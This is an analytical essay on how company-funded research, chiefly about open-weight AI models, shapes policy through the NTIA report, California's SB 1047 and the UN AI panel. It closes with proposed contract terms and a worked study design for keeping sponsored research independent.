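Neither version requires witnesses to disclose grants from companies. The chief executive of an AI start-up would have to disclose the job, but a professor whose laboratory is funded by a grant from Meta could testify about open-weight models without mentioning it. According to Legilist, a resolution introduced in November 2021 would have replaced the question about fiduciary roles with one about organisations that had received certain foreign payments. The House did not adopt the change.

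Disclosure also depends on what counts as "related to the subject matter" of a hearing. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, by the watchdog group POGO, found that witnesses from the Atlantic Council, a think tank, had disclosed no federal grants or contracts, although its annual report listed six US government offices as major donors. Witnesses can easily treat donors who give general support as unrelated to any particular hearing.

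People who comment on a proposed federal regulation generally do not have to disclose who paid them or who funded the research they attach. Companies also do not have to report such comments as lobbying contacts, because the Lobbying Disclosure Act exempts replies to Federal Register notices. A nonbinding 2013 recommendation from the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, addressed part of this gap. *Science in the Administrative Process* urged agencies to give the public access to the data and literature behind their decisions, and to seek disclosure of conflicts of interest in research.

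President Trump's May 2025 order, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, formally sets a higher standard by listing nine qualities that science in federal agencies should have, including reproducibility, openness about uncertainty and freedom from conflicts of interest. If an agency applied the conflict-of-interest requirement literally to outside evidence, it would have to ignore almost every pre-release safety test of a model, because the developer usually runs it.

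The European Union has the strictest of these rules. Article 68 of its AI Act provides for a panel of experts to advise on general-purpose AI models and warn of serious risks. Members must be independent of any company that provides AI systems or models, and each must publish a declaration of interests. The independence requirement does not mention chip makers or foundations, so readers have to look for those ties in the declarations. The rule also covers only the experts, so an independent member may still rely on a study that Meta paid for without anyone having to mention the funding.

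### The NTIA report on open weights

The fullest public record of a government weighing evidence on open weights from parties with a stake in the outcome comes from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. In October 2023 President Biden ordered a public consultation and a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It published its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), that July and based it largely on those comments and events.

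It cites people and organisations with very different interests. They include Meta, Stability AI, Hugging Face and Databricks, which released or hosted open-weight models, and OpenAI, which sold closed ones. Intel and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also commented, as did trade associations, civil liberties groups, biosecurity researchers and organisations that wanted tighter regulation of AI.

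NTIA decided to consider only marginal risks and benefits. A risk had to meet three conditions to count:

1. It is greater with open weights than with closed models of the same kind.
2. It is greater with these models than with smaller ones or with other technology, such as search engines.
3. Future open releases would add to it, over and above the open models already available.

Meta's comment had asked for a comparison with closed models and existing technology, which are roughly the first two conditions. NTIA's third condition made restrictions harder to justify than Meta's proposal would have, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The agency recognised part of this problem, writing that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist, and that the third condition matters most when the government is considering limits on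 weights.

### Whose work the endnotes cite

NTIA wrote that commenters "generally agreed" with the marginal approach, citing 17 comments in an endnote. At least eight came from companies or business associations: Meta, Microsoft, GitHub (owned by Microsoft), Databricks, Holistic AI, the Consumer Technology Association, the software industry group BSA and the US Chamber of Commerce. Others came from organisations that don't sell models, including Public Knowledge and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

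These comments were also less independent of one another than they look, because several of the sources in the note trace back to one group of researchers. One comment came from Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, and Bommasani was a lead author of the paper by Kapoor and colleagues that set out the six-step framework for marginal risk. The Johns Hopkins comment cited the same paper, and NTIA also listed the paper as further support.

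NTIA also cites Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), written at Hugging Face, and *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by Hubinger and colleagues, many of whom worked at Anthropic. The table shows how visible these company ties were in the endnotes.

| Source | Company tie | What NTIA used it for | Could readers see the tie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's comment | Releases open-weight models | The case for measuring marginal risk | Yes |
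| OpenAI's comment | Sells closed models | An example of a developer stopping state-backed hackers | Yes |
| GitHub's comment | Owned by Microsoft | The case for comparing open models with closed ones and web search | Only if they knew who owned GitHub |
| Solaiman | Hugging Face | The idea that openness is a matter of degree | Yes, the citation names the company |
| Hubinger and colleagues | Anthropic | The limits of safeguards | No |
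| Kapoor and colleagues | Eight of 25 authors had ties to organisations that release, host or promote open models | Marginal risk, hacking, abusive images, disinformation and competition | No |

NTIA cites Kapoor and colleagues directly in at least nine endnotes and never mentions the authors' industry ties. This is normal, since citations name authors but not their employers. As a result, a paper that a company's staff helped write looks like any other academic source, while a comment submitted by the company carries its name.

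NTIA used the paper partly to reassure, but also cited it for the finding that open models add to the risk of sexual images made without consent.

The agency knew that companies can profit from openness. In its notes on competition, it quoted Mozilla's warning that large companies could co-opt openness, and a comment from the American Civil Liberties Union and others that developers might later withdraw their commitment to it. It also observed that open models benefit the large cloud companies. The notes on public safety contain no similar discussion of who stood to gain from the evidence about risk.

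### Why NTIA advised monitoring

NTIA concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Most research covered models that were already public, so it provided little evidence about future ones. NTIA also excluded the many open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, although some small models were highly capable. Even if officials could predict a future model's capabilities exactly, they would struggle to estimate how much risk its release would add.

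The agency therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds and be ready to act, possibly by restricting access to weights. The plan relied on open models taking months or years to match the best closed ones, which would let officials test the closed models first and treat the results as an early warning.

NTIA acknowledged that demanding firm evidence before acting has a serious weakness, because evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a dangerous model was released. Nobody can recall published weights, so waiting for evidence does more harm when it turns out to be a mistake.

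NTIA's report also offered little evidence for one of its most reassuring statements, that no current model, open or closed, offered uplift on tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons compared with information on the internet. The endnote to that sentence cites no supporting study and instead gives a possible counterexample, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold. Nearby notes cite RAND's 2024 experiment, which was too small to settle the question. Since RAND had no model to sell, the example suggests that an agency can overstate weak evidence in companies' favor without their help.

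### Did NTIA adopt the companies' view?

Meta, Microsoft and GitHub wanted the government to measure marginal risk, and NTIA did so, but that alone does not show that the companies persuaded the agency. Officials may agree with a company because they relied on its evidence or someone else's, or because both started from the same argument.

One way to tell these apart is to check what support remains without the company-linked sources. Without the companies, the trade associations and the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, NTIA would still have had support for the marginal approach from civil society groups and biosecurity researchers. That support is a little weaker than it looks, because some of these groups, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology, accept donations from technology companies. The main argument for monitoring would be almost unaffected, since it rests on the lack of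 evidence about future models.

NTIA's conclusions differed in part from what companies had argued. Databricks wanted the government to allow open weights "even at the frontier level", and GitHub argued that the available evidence did not justify restrictions. NTIA agreed with GitHub about the evidence at the time but refused to rule out later restrictions. It also suggested mandatory audits and disclosures, where appropriate, for both open and closed models.

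The companies and NTIA seem to have drawn on the same argument, which academics had already put into a convenient form. The companies more plausibly influenced how NTIA framed the question than what it concluded. Once NTIA had defined the relevant danger as the risk a release adds beyond that of existing models, it was likely to find "not enough evidence", whoever supplied the studies.

### California

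California's bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models, those costing more than $100 million to train, to adopt safety plans and be able to shut the models down. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it. After the bill's author accepted some of Anthropic's amendments, the company judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. In August 2024 Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill would harm universities and open source developers, partly because of the shutdown requirement.

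Critics of Li's article pointed out that she was also running World Labs, a start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's most active opponents. How much the tie matters depends on the claim. Anyone could check her point about shutdowns against the text. The version the legislature passed limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control, so it would not have covered copies on other people's computers. Her prediction that the bill would discourage companies from sharing models was a judgement that readers could not check, so they had more reason to consider her interests.

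Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest models and lacked an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He named no industry study, so the veto cannot be traced to one.

On the same day, Newsom announced that Li would help lead work on a better-founded approach, with Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. His office introduced Li as the "godmother of AI", a description that left out her company and its investors. Her company, World Labs, had publicly announced $230 million in funding about two weeks earlier and named Andreessen Horowitz among its backers, but people reading about the appointment had to make the connection themselves. A better disclosure would have mentioned her role and shares in World Labs and Andreessen Horowitz's position on the bill.

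The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Bommasani and Percy Liang, who had both worked on the marginal-risk framework that NTIA cited, also co-wrote it. The report recommends more transparency from developers, independent risk assessment, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system. It uses the tobacco and energy industries as examples of what can go wrong when companies withhold evidence of harm.

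Li's investors would probably have dictated different recommendations. That is only weak evidence of independence, though, because AI investors may well have preferred a transparency law to SB 1047. Newsom signed a transparency law in September 2025.

### Meta's research before APEC ministers

Sponsors can also take findings directly to governments. In August 2025, the Linux Foundation's head of research presented results from the first phase of its work with Meta to APEC's digital and AI ministers in Incheon, South Korea. According to Carter, the Foundation published the full report, *The Value of Open Source AI for APEC Economies*, to coincide with the leaders' meeting in Gyeongju at the end of October.

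Ministers therefore heard the findings more than two months before outsiders could check the full report, which contained the errors and borrowed figures described earlier. The timing was good for publicity, but critics had no chance to correct the figures before ministers heard them.

The report also recommended that governments adopt national AI strategies that "embrace open models by default", supported by changes to public procurement, developer training and ways to share knowledge. Meta would benefit from these policies if governments counted its models as open. Carter described the research as a collaboration with Meta, which is accurate but omits that Meta commissioned it. She also said that the return on investing in openness, "as upcoming research will reveal, is compelling!"

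The presentation is evidence of access, but none of this shows that any minister changed a policy. To find evidence of influence, a researcher would have to compare drafts of a ministerial statement or national strategy from before and after the meeting, or find officials who cited the work as a reason for a decision.

### US policy since the NTIA report

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, six months after NTIA recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for danger. No separate law supported the monitoring programme. The new administration asked the public for ideas, received more than 10,000 comments, and published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan encouraged open-weight models, left the decision to release them to developers, and gave NTIA the new task of helping small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

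The plan favoured open weights for reasons that companies had also given in their submissions. It said that start-ups can use open models without depending on one supplier, businesses can keep sensitive data to themselves, and academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments. It also said that American open models had strategic value because they could become global standards. Most of these claims are plausible, and some are nearly true by definition, but the plan cited no research for them, so readers cannot tell whether officials relied on sponsored studies, independent ones or none.

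Since then, the government's main published evidence on open-weight models has come from its own testers at CAISI. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI later tested several Moonshot models, including Kimi K3.

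Replacing company research with government research removes the companies' interest but introduces the Commerce Department's stake in American business. CAISI's tests can show that a Chinese model is easy to misuse, but not that its country of origin makes it more dangerous than an American open-weight model. Showing that would require testing both models in the same way, with their safeguards removed.

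The government can also act without publishing much evidence. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic disable two closed models worldwide, then lifted the suspension 18 days later. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticised this as a use of executive discretion outside any statutory process. Export controls would be much less effective against an open-weight model that had already been released, because officials could stop the developer from hosting it but could not undo its publication. Officials therefore have a reason to examine evidence before release, when most of it comes from the developer.

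### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and assess how AI is changing people's lives. The dispute over the panel's independence concerns its members, donors and the evidence it uses. The panel does not pay companies for studies or receive money from them directly.

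When governments set up the UN's AI panel, they left the question of conflicts of interest largely open. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, they could not agree on detailed principles, so the founding document did not set out how the panel would adopt its rules of procedure. By contrast, member states decide the conflict-of-interest rules for the UN's scientific bodies on climate change and biodiversity.

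When the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its artificial intelligence panel, the first objection came from Ukraine's representative, who complained that Russia's nominee helped to run a leading state-owned bank, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The complaint did not concern AI companies. In September 2026, panel member Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, warned against alarmist talk about AI, saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). News reports gave her job alongside her comment, so readers could take her employer into account.

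Tucker and colleagues complained in July 2026 that the panel's first report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions, and that it included no declarations of members' interests. They also noticed that the panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but then relied heavily on evidence from developers, or sources close to them, for its claims about what AI can do. The panel did not explain how it had corrected for this.

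Other international bodies offer several models for handling members' interests:

- The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database.
- The World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and reports.
- The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential, and a standing committee reviews them.

Tucker and colleagues favoured the first model, together with a standing committee that could exclude members from particular decisions. They stressed that the missing declarations were not evidence that industry controlled the panel. (Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article has received money from the Omidyar Network. The article discloses both.)

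On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times published an investigation into the panel's links with people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. The UN thereby admitted that some ties could sway members' judgement, but the report could still be honest. It also isn't obvious which way such ties would sway them. A donor who backed an AI company may want its stake to grow, may have invested because of worries about AI risk, or both. Tucker and colleagues thought the report gave too much space to catastrophic risk, while Barral thought the public debate did. Published declarations would not settle that disagreement, but they would let readers learn about the ties without relying on journalists.

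### Counting signs of industry influence

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to measure industry's influence over AI policy. Regulatory capture happens when public bodies come to serve the industry they are supposed to oversee. The researchers listed 27 mechanisms that can lead to it, such as lobbying, hiring former officials, funding research and playing down risks. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles.

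The team drew the first 25 articles at random from 100 that its experts had collected on regulation and capture. For the rest, it searched for news around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, which produced 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters stories, narrowed them to 181 by their titles and sampled 75.

| | Experts' collection | Reuters sample |
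|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances found | 79 | 170 |
| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with no sign of capture | 0 | 11 |
| Articles that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles that mention a "revolving door" between government and industry | 24% | 5% |

The differences show that the result depends strongly on which articles are chosen. The Reuters figures are the better guide to how often these mechanisms appear in ordinary news, because the experts chose the other articles for showing capture. Even the Reuters figures, though, describe coverage of four unusually political events.

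An "instance" is a label that two researchers agreed to attach to an article. It is not necessarily a separate act by a company, since two articles may report the same meeting and one act may receive several labels. The labelling also required much judgement. Working separately, the two researchers assigned to each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any labels they could not agree on. The final list is usable, but another team could easily arrive at a different total.

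Many of the instances have little to do with evidence. In one of the largest groups, companies broke or stretched laws on copyright, privacy, competition and labour. Others do concern research, including the funding of research and education, and "speculative studies" that lack scientific rigour. The team also counts "government adopting industry framing", meaning that officials repeat industry positions and give others little attention. This label does not show why the officials held the view. NTIA's use of marginal risk might qualify, even though academics and civil society groups had also recommended it.

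Birhane and colleagues are clear that their results do not speak to cause. To estimate an effect, researchers would need policies that changed and similar ones that did not, and a way to tell whether industry activity made the difference. The study is more useful as a checklist of things to look for in a particular case. (The lab that led the work receives grants from the MacArthur Foundation, Luminate and part of the Omidyar Group, among others. The Omidyar Network Fund also supports the UN panel.)

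### Can rival interests check each other?

There is a respectable argument that none of this is a serious problem. Officials know that Meta's comments will favour open weights and that OpenAI's may not. Each company has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, and officials hear from both and can decide between them, as a court does with opposing parties.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, shows how sceptical officials can learn everything an interested party knows without forcing it to disclose, provided the party can hide information but cannot lie about it. Suppose a developer has privately tested a model and scored its safety from 1, the worst, to 5. A developer with a 5 will publish. Officials can then infer that a silent developer has a score of 4 or less, so a developer with a 4 will publish to avoid being taken for something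 worse. The same reasoning applies to a 3 and then a 2, until only developers with a 1 have any reason to stay silent. The paper also shows that competition between parties with opposed interests can protect less sophisticated officials, because one side may want to reveal what the other hides.

In its consultation, NTIA asked how long open models take to catch up with closed ones, which mattered for its early-warning plan. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that favoured regulation, estimated about a year and a half. Stability AI, which released open models, cited recent gaps of eight to ten months. Meta replied that no general estimate was possible. After receiving such different answers, NTIA recommended that the government measure the lag itself.

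But the argument depends on conditions that often fail in this field. Officials can draw a conclusion from silence about a test only if they know the test exists, and developers rarely announce the tests they decide not to publish. Officials also have to be able to verify the results. When Meta left the numbers out of its Llama 3 study of chemical and biological attacks, sceptical officials should have assumed the numbers were unfavourable, but a rival could not supply them because only Meta had the data.

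Rival companies sometimes agree. Meta and OpenAI both opposed SB 1047, despite their different products, because it would have imposed new duties on both. When companies share an interest, universities, charities and advocacy groups have to make the opposing case, usually with less money and less access to models.

Officials can allow for an interest only if they can see it, and even then they may allow for it too little, as the volunteers in the coin-jar experiment did. An official reading the NTIA report could easily see that Meta's comment came from Meta, but would have had to look up 25 authors to discover the company ties behind some of the academic support for Meta's preferred method.

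## Setting up a funded study so that its findings can be trusted

Researchers can most easily protect a study from its sponsor's influence before they sign the contract, while they can still turn down the funding. The terms below also help an honest sponsor, because readers have more reason to believe a favourable result that the sponsor could not have arranged.

### Seven terms to settle before signing

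1. *The question.* A sponsor that sets the question can get the answer it wants from entirely honest researchers. It is safer to let the sponsor propose a subject and give the researchers, or an outside panel, the final decision on the question and the comparison. The sponsor may then pay for an answer it can't use, so some companies will refuse.
2. *A plan and pass marks, registered in public before the work starts.* These stop anyone from moving a threshold after seeing the results. They cost some weeks and some flexibility. They are also easy to overrate, because researchers often depart from their plans and a company can look at its own data privately before it proposes a study. The plan therefore needs a dated log of changes and a signed statement of what the sponsor has already analysed.
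3. *Data and code in the researchers' hands.* Otherwise the sponsor decides what they see. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an earlier data-sharing scheme in which academics waited almost two years for Facebook data. After publishing several papers, they learned that it omitted nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing suggests that Facebook did this on purpose, but the academics had no other data to check it against. Holding the data means paying for secure storage and taking on legal duties to protect people's privacy.
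4. *A right to publish without approval.* This prevents a sponsor from burying bad news. A study of biological risk may need an exception for dangerous details, in which case the contract should list what the researchers must leave out and name an outsider to settle disputes. Some companies will offer less access in return.
5. *One round of sponsor comments, with a deadline.* Three weeks is enough to point out factual errors and confidential information. The authors then publish the comments with their replies, so the sponsor can't soften the wording through months of private negotiation. The sponsor may be less candid if it knows that others will read its comments.
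6. *A fixed payment.* The sponsor should pay the full sum to a third party at the start, for release on set dates or when the team finishes stated pieces of work. It then has less power over a team that works badly, so somebody else has to judge quality. A fixed fee also doesn't remove the hope of another contract.
7. *A reviewer from the opposing side.* If an open-weight developer is paying, a closed-model company or a group that favours restrictions could nominate someone to criticise the plan and later the draft. This person may notice a weak baseline that everyone on the team considers natural. The review adds delay and a risk of leaks, and a hostile reviewer may object to everything, so the same deadline should apply and the reviewer should have no veto.

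### The Health Effects Institute

The best-known arrangement of this kind is the Health Effects Institute (HEI), in air pollution research. In 1977 the US Clean Air Act began requiring vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected health. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the companies distrusted each other, and *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022) describes the result as "dueling, defensive science". In 1980 the two sides launched HEI, which Greenbaum later ran, to produce evidence that both could trust.

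The EPA and the vehicle industry share the core funding of the Health Effects Institute (HEI), whose *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025) lists 19 vehicle and engine companies as sponsors. The head of the EPA and the main companies agree on the board of directors, but the board appoints two scientific committees without needing their approval. One committee chooses studies by open competition, and the other reviews every final report and publishes a commentary with it. Researchers can publish freely in journals, but they must also give HEI a full account of every analysis they ran, including those that found nothing.

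Sponsors help to set priorities and may comment on a draft call for applications. The Health Effects Institute's *Conflict of Interest Policies* bar sponsors' employees from sitting on either committee, applying for money or taking part in funding decisions. But these employees may join a laboratory visit if they have the most suitable expertise, and they sometimes review special reports.

HEI's hardest test concerned two studies, by Harvard and the American Cancer Society, that linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates. The studies formed the scientific basis for US air standards set in 1997, and industry groups and lawmakers questioned their reliability. Harvard and the Society asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and opened their data to a team that HEI chose by competition (Health Effects Institute, 2013). Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa led the work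 from 1998 to 2000, and his team confirmed the original findings. The reanalysis strengthened the case for regulating pollution, even though vehicle makers had helped to fund HEI.

Most of this account comes from HEI itself, which has an interest in looking independent. But David Michaels, a public health professor and a severe critic of corporate science, praised HEI at the National Academies workshop for balancing one funder's bias against another's. HEI Energy's *Sponsors* shows that oil and gas companies have since joined the EPA and a foundation in a similar programme.

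HEI takes no positions on policy, because its board worries that later results would look like support for earlier opinions. The Linux Foundation's report for Meta, by contrast, urged governments to adopt open models by default.

The main drawback of HEI's approach is that it is slow. *Air Quality Standards*, an early audit by GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, found only four projects complete and 49 under way, at an estimated cost of $15 million. The particle reanalysis took about two years, and developers of open-weight models may release several new generations in that time. Because sponsors influence its priorities, HEI could also neglect a question that neither the government nor the industry wants to ask.

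### Meta and the 2020 election studies

Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election began with terms that looked strong. Facebook (2020), as the company was then called, promised not to pay the 17 outside researchers. Both sides would register their plans, and the company could remove confidential or personal information from papers but could not reject them. It also planned to release anonymised data and invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment publicly.

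Wagner spent more than 500 hours in the project's meetings. He judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model for others. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he explained where it fell short:

- Meta paid for the whole project, although the academics took no money for themselves.
- The academics never held the raw data on individual users. They checked code and watched Meta's staff run analyses on a shared screen.
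- Meta would not let them invent and test new changes to its products.
- For one paper, Meta refused to supply data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data after all. Wagner couldn't tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.
- Meta's staff recommended finishing the experiments first, and these were the papers they thought least likely to show large effects. The experiments were also the quickest to analyse, so there was an innocent reason to start with them.

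Meta also wanted to publish its own interpretation before the first papers appeared, but held off when the lead academics objected. When the papers came out, Meta claimed in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence". Wagner, quoted by the University of Wisconsin-Madison, said that Meta had "set the agenda in ways that affected the overall independence of the researchers".

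A more serious problem emerged later. Meta had taken 63 undisclosed emergency measures that altered Facebook's normal, algorithmic feed around the election. In an experiment that ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues had compared users of that feed with users given a chronological one, and found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

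*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) used another set of Meta's data to estimate how much the feed had changed. In that data, untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day. If the emergency changes caused all of that fall and had applied throughout the experiment, the normal feed would have contained only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the time-ordered one, instead of 40.9% less.

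That calculation is rough because the period of lower exposure overlapped with only a little over half of the experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. A surge in false stories about the election may also have hidden part of the changes' effect. Guess and colleagues had warned that another ranking system might give different results, but readers did not know that the system had changed during the study. The editors of *Science* later wrote that Meta's emergency measures might have affected the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

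The registered plan restricted the researchers but did not prevent Meta from changing its product. A contract should therefore require the sponsor to leave the product unchanged during a study or to report every relevant change immediately. Researchers who test open weights can avoid the problem by keeping their own copy of the model, which the developer cannot alter.

The project was also slow. Facebook expected the first papers in mid-2021, but they did not appear until July 2023. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) published another nearly five years after the work began. The academics worked unpaid, which protected them from one kind of influence, but Wagner pointed out that this arrangement would exclude researchers whose universities could not cover their costs.

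### Pooled funds, unpaid evaluators and governments

Several arrangements in AI partly separate funders from researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. A nonprofit ran the fund at first, and the Forum took over in 2025. Pooling the money makes grant holders less dependent on any one company, but all four companies had large businesses in closed models, and no government agency provided half the money. The fund therefore lacks the balance between opposed funders that Michaels admired in HEI.

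METR, the nonprofit that reviewed OpenAI's worst-case study, has a policy of taking no payment from AI developers for its evaluations. Donors fund the work instead, though METR has accepted free model access and computing credits. The policy means METR won't lose a fee by reporting bad news, but it could still lose access, and it needed OpenAI's approval before it could publish its account of the review.

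| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the studies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle industry | Independent committee, with final approval by the board | Slow; sponsors influence priorities |
| 2020 election studies | Meta | Academics, within limits set by Meta | Meta held the data and could change the product |
| AI Safety Fund | AI companies and philanthropies | The fund, through calls for proposals | No government payer to balance the companies |
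| METR | Mainly donors | METR, when developers give access | Depends on developers for early access |
| UK and US government institutes | Taxpayers | The institutes, within government priorities | Political aims; programmes can end with a change of government |

### What could work for open-weight models

HEI's structure could work for questions that come up with every release, such as how much a new model adds to existing risks or what it costs to run. Open-weight developers, closed-model developers and a government could each pay a third. To avoid HEI's delays, the fund would need research teams already under contract and a standard plan they could apply to a new model within weeks. The companies would have to agree on a board, which may be difficult, but the EPA and the vehicle makers did so from a poor starting point.

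Such a fund is more practical for open-weight models than for social media because the weights are public. If the developer dislikes the plan, the team can download the model and go ahead anyway, an option the election researchers did not have.

Researchers comparing open and closed models still depend on companies' permission to test the closed ones. A company can change its model during a study, withdraw it or close the researchers' account, so the team should record the version and price of each closed model throughout. Government institutes are better placed to run tests before release and to study the most dangerous subjects, because they can keep sensitive results secret and sometimes persuade companies to switch off safeguards.

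### Should researchers refuse company money?

The simplest protection is to refuse company money. A research group that takes none has no company grant to lose and needs no elaborate contract to prove its independence. Refusal is usually the better choice when a company wants a study of its own product and another funder would support the work.

Excluding companies can severely limit research, though. Wagner thought that the election researchers could not have run their experiments on Facebook without Meta. Companies also employ many of the people who know how to train large models, and they own much of the hardware needed to modify the largest ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are among the strongest critics of industry influence, oppose an absolute barrier between companies and universities because researchers would lose access to data and their findings would be less likely to improve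 products.

The seven terms should apply to every funder, because philanthropies and governments have aims too. A group that refuses company money but gives a foundation control over the question and the publication date is no more independent than if a company had that control.

Michaels suggested that companies responsible for hazardous chemicals should pay for research but have no control over it. Similarly, AI developers could be required to pay a fee into an independent fund. Researchers would then not have to ask companies for grants, but the fee would require legislation, and someone would have to decide whether a developer that gives its model away should pay as much as one that sells access.

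Without such a fund, researchers could reasonably take a company's money if they hold the data and can publish without the company's approval. They should turn it down if the company insists on controlling both the data and publication, however large the grant.

### A worked example: are open models cheaper?

Suppose a company that releases open-weight models wants to show that these models save businesses money. It proposes to survey managers on whether they think open models are cheaper, and to supply case studies itself. This proposal resembles some of the research Meta commissioned from the Linux Foundation, and it would measure opinion more than cost. The following design, which uses invented figures, would better test whether the models save money.

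The question becomes whether an open-weight model costs a business less than a closed one that drafts replies to customers' emails equally well.

The team recruits 200 medium-sized businesses from a public register rather than the sponsor's customer list. All of them plan to start using a model for this task and are willing to use either an open or a closed one. The team randomly assigns half to each kind, so that businesses with better programmers do not all end up in one group.

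The study compares the cheapest suitable open model with the cheapest suitable closed one. Engineers with no ties to the sponsor test models on 200 of each business's old emails, and graders who don't know which model wrote a reply decide whether it is acceptable. Each business gets the cheapest model in its assigned group that writes acceptable replies to at least 90% of the emails. Small, cheap closed models are eligible, since leaving them out would exaggerate the saving from open models. If a business gives up on an open model and buys a closed one, its costs still count in the open group, because a failed attempt is one of the costs of choosing an open model.

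The main outcome is the total cost per 1,000 acceptable replies over 12 months. This cost includes fees or machines, setup, staff time, security and correcting bad drafts. The team takes these figures from invoices and time records, not from managers' impressions.

If 160 businesses supply complete records, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a true 20% difference in costs between groups. This assumes that about two thirds of the businesses in each group have costs between 61% and 165% of the typical figure.

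The registered plan also fixes the wording of the conclusion. The team will call open models cheaper only if the whole 95% confidence interval shows a saving, and the same rule applies to closed models. If the study finds that open models cost 12% less, with an interval from 25% less to 3% more, the team must report that the result is inconclusive, and the sponsor can't advertise a 12% saving as fact.

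The contract contains these terms:

- The sponsor proposes the subject, but three people with no ties to any model developer approve the question and the plan.
- The team registers the plan before it recruits the first business.
- The sponsor declares any discount, technical help or product change that could affect the businesses in the study. The team keeps copies of the open models and a weekly record of all prices.
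- A university holds the data and code, and releases an anonymised version with the paper. The sponsor gets no early results.
- The sponsor pays the full sum to a third party before recruitment starts. If it withdraws, the team can use the money to finish the work and publish it.
- The sponsor sees the draft once and has 21 days to comment. The team publishes the comments with its replies and needs nobody's approval.
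- A closed-model company nominates a reviewer, who has 21 days to comment on the plan and another 21 on the draft.
- The sponsor makes no announcement before the paper is public. Any advertisement that quotes the result must give the confidence interval and say which businesses took part.

Set-up and record-keeping would cost $10,000 per business, or $2 million in total before the researchers' salaries, far more than a survey. Halving the sample would save $1 million, but the smallest difference the study could reliably detect would rise from 20% to about 27%.
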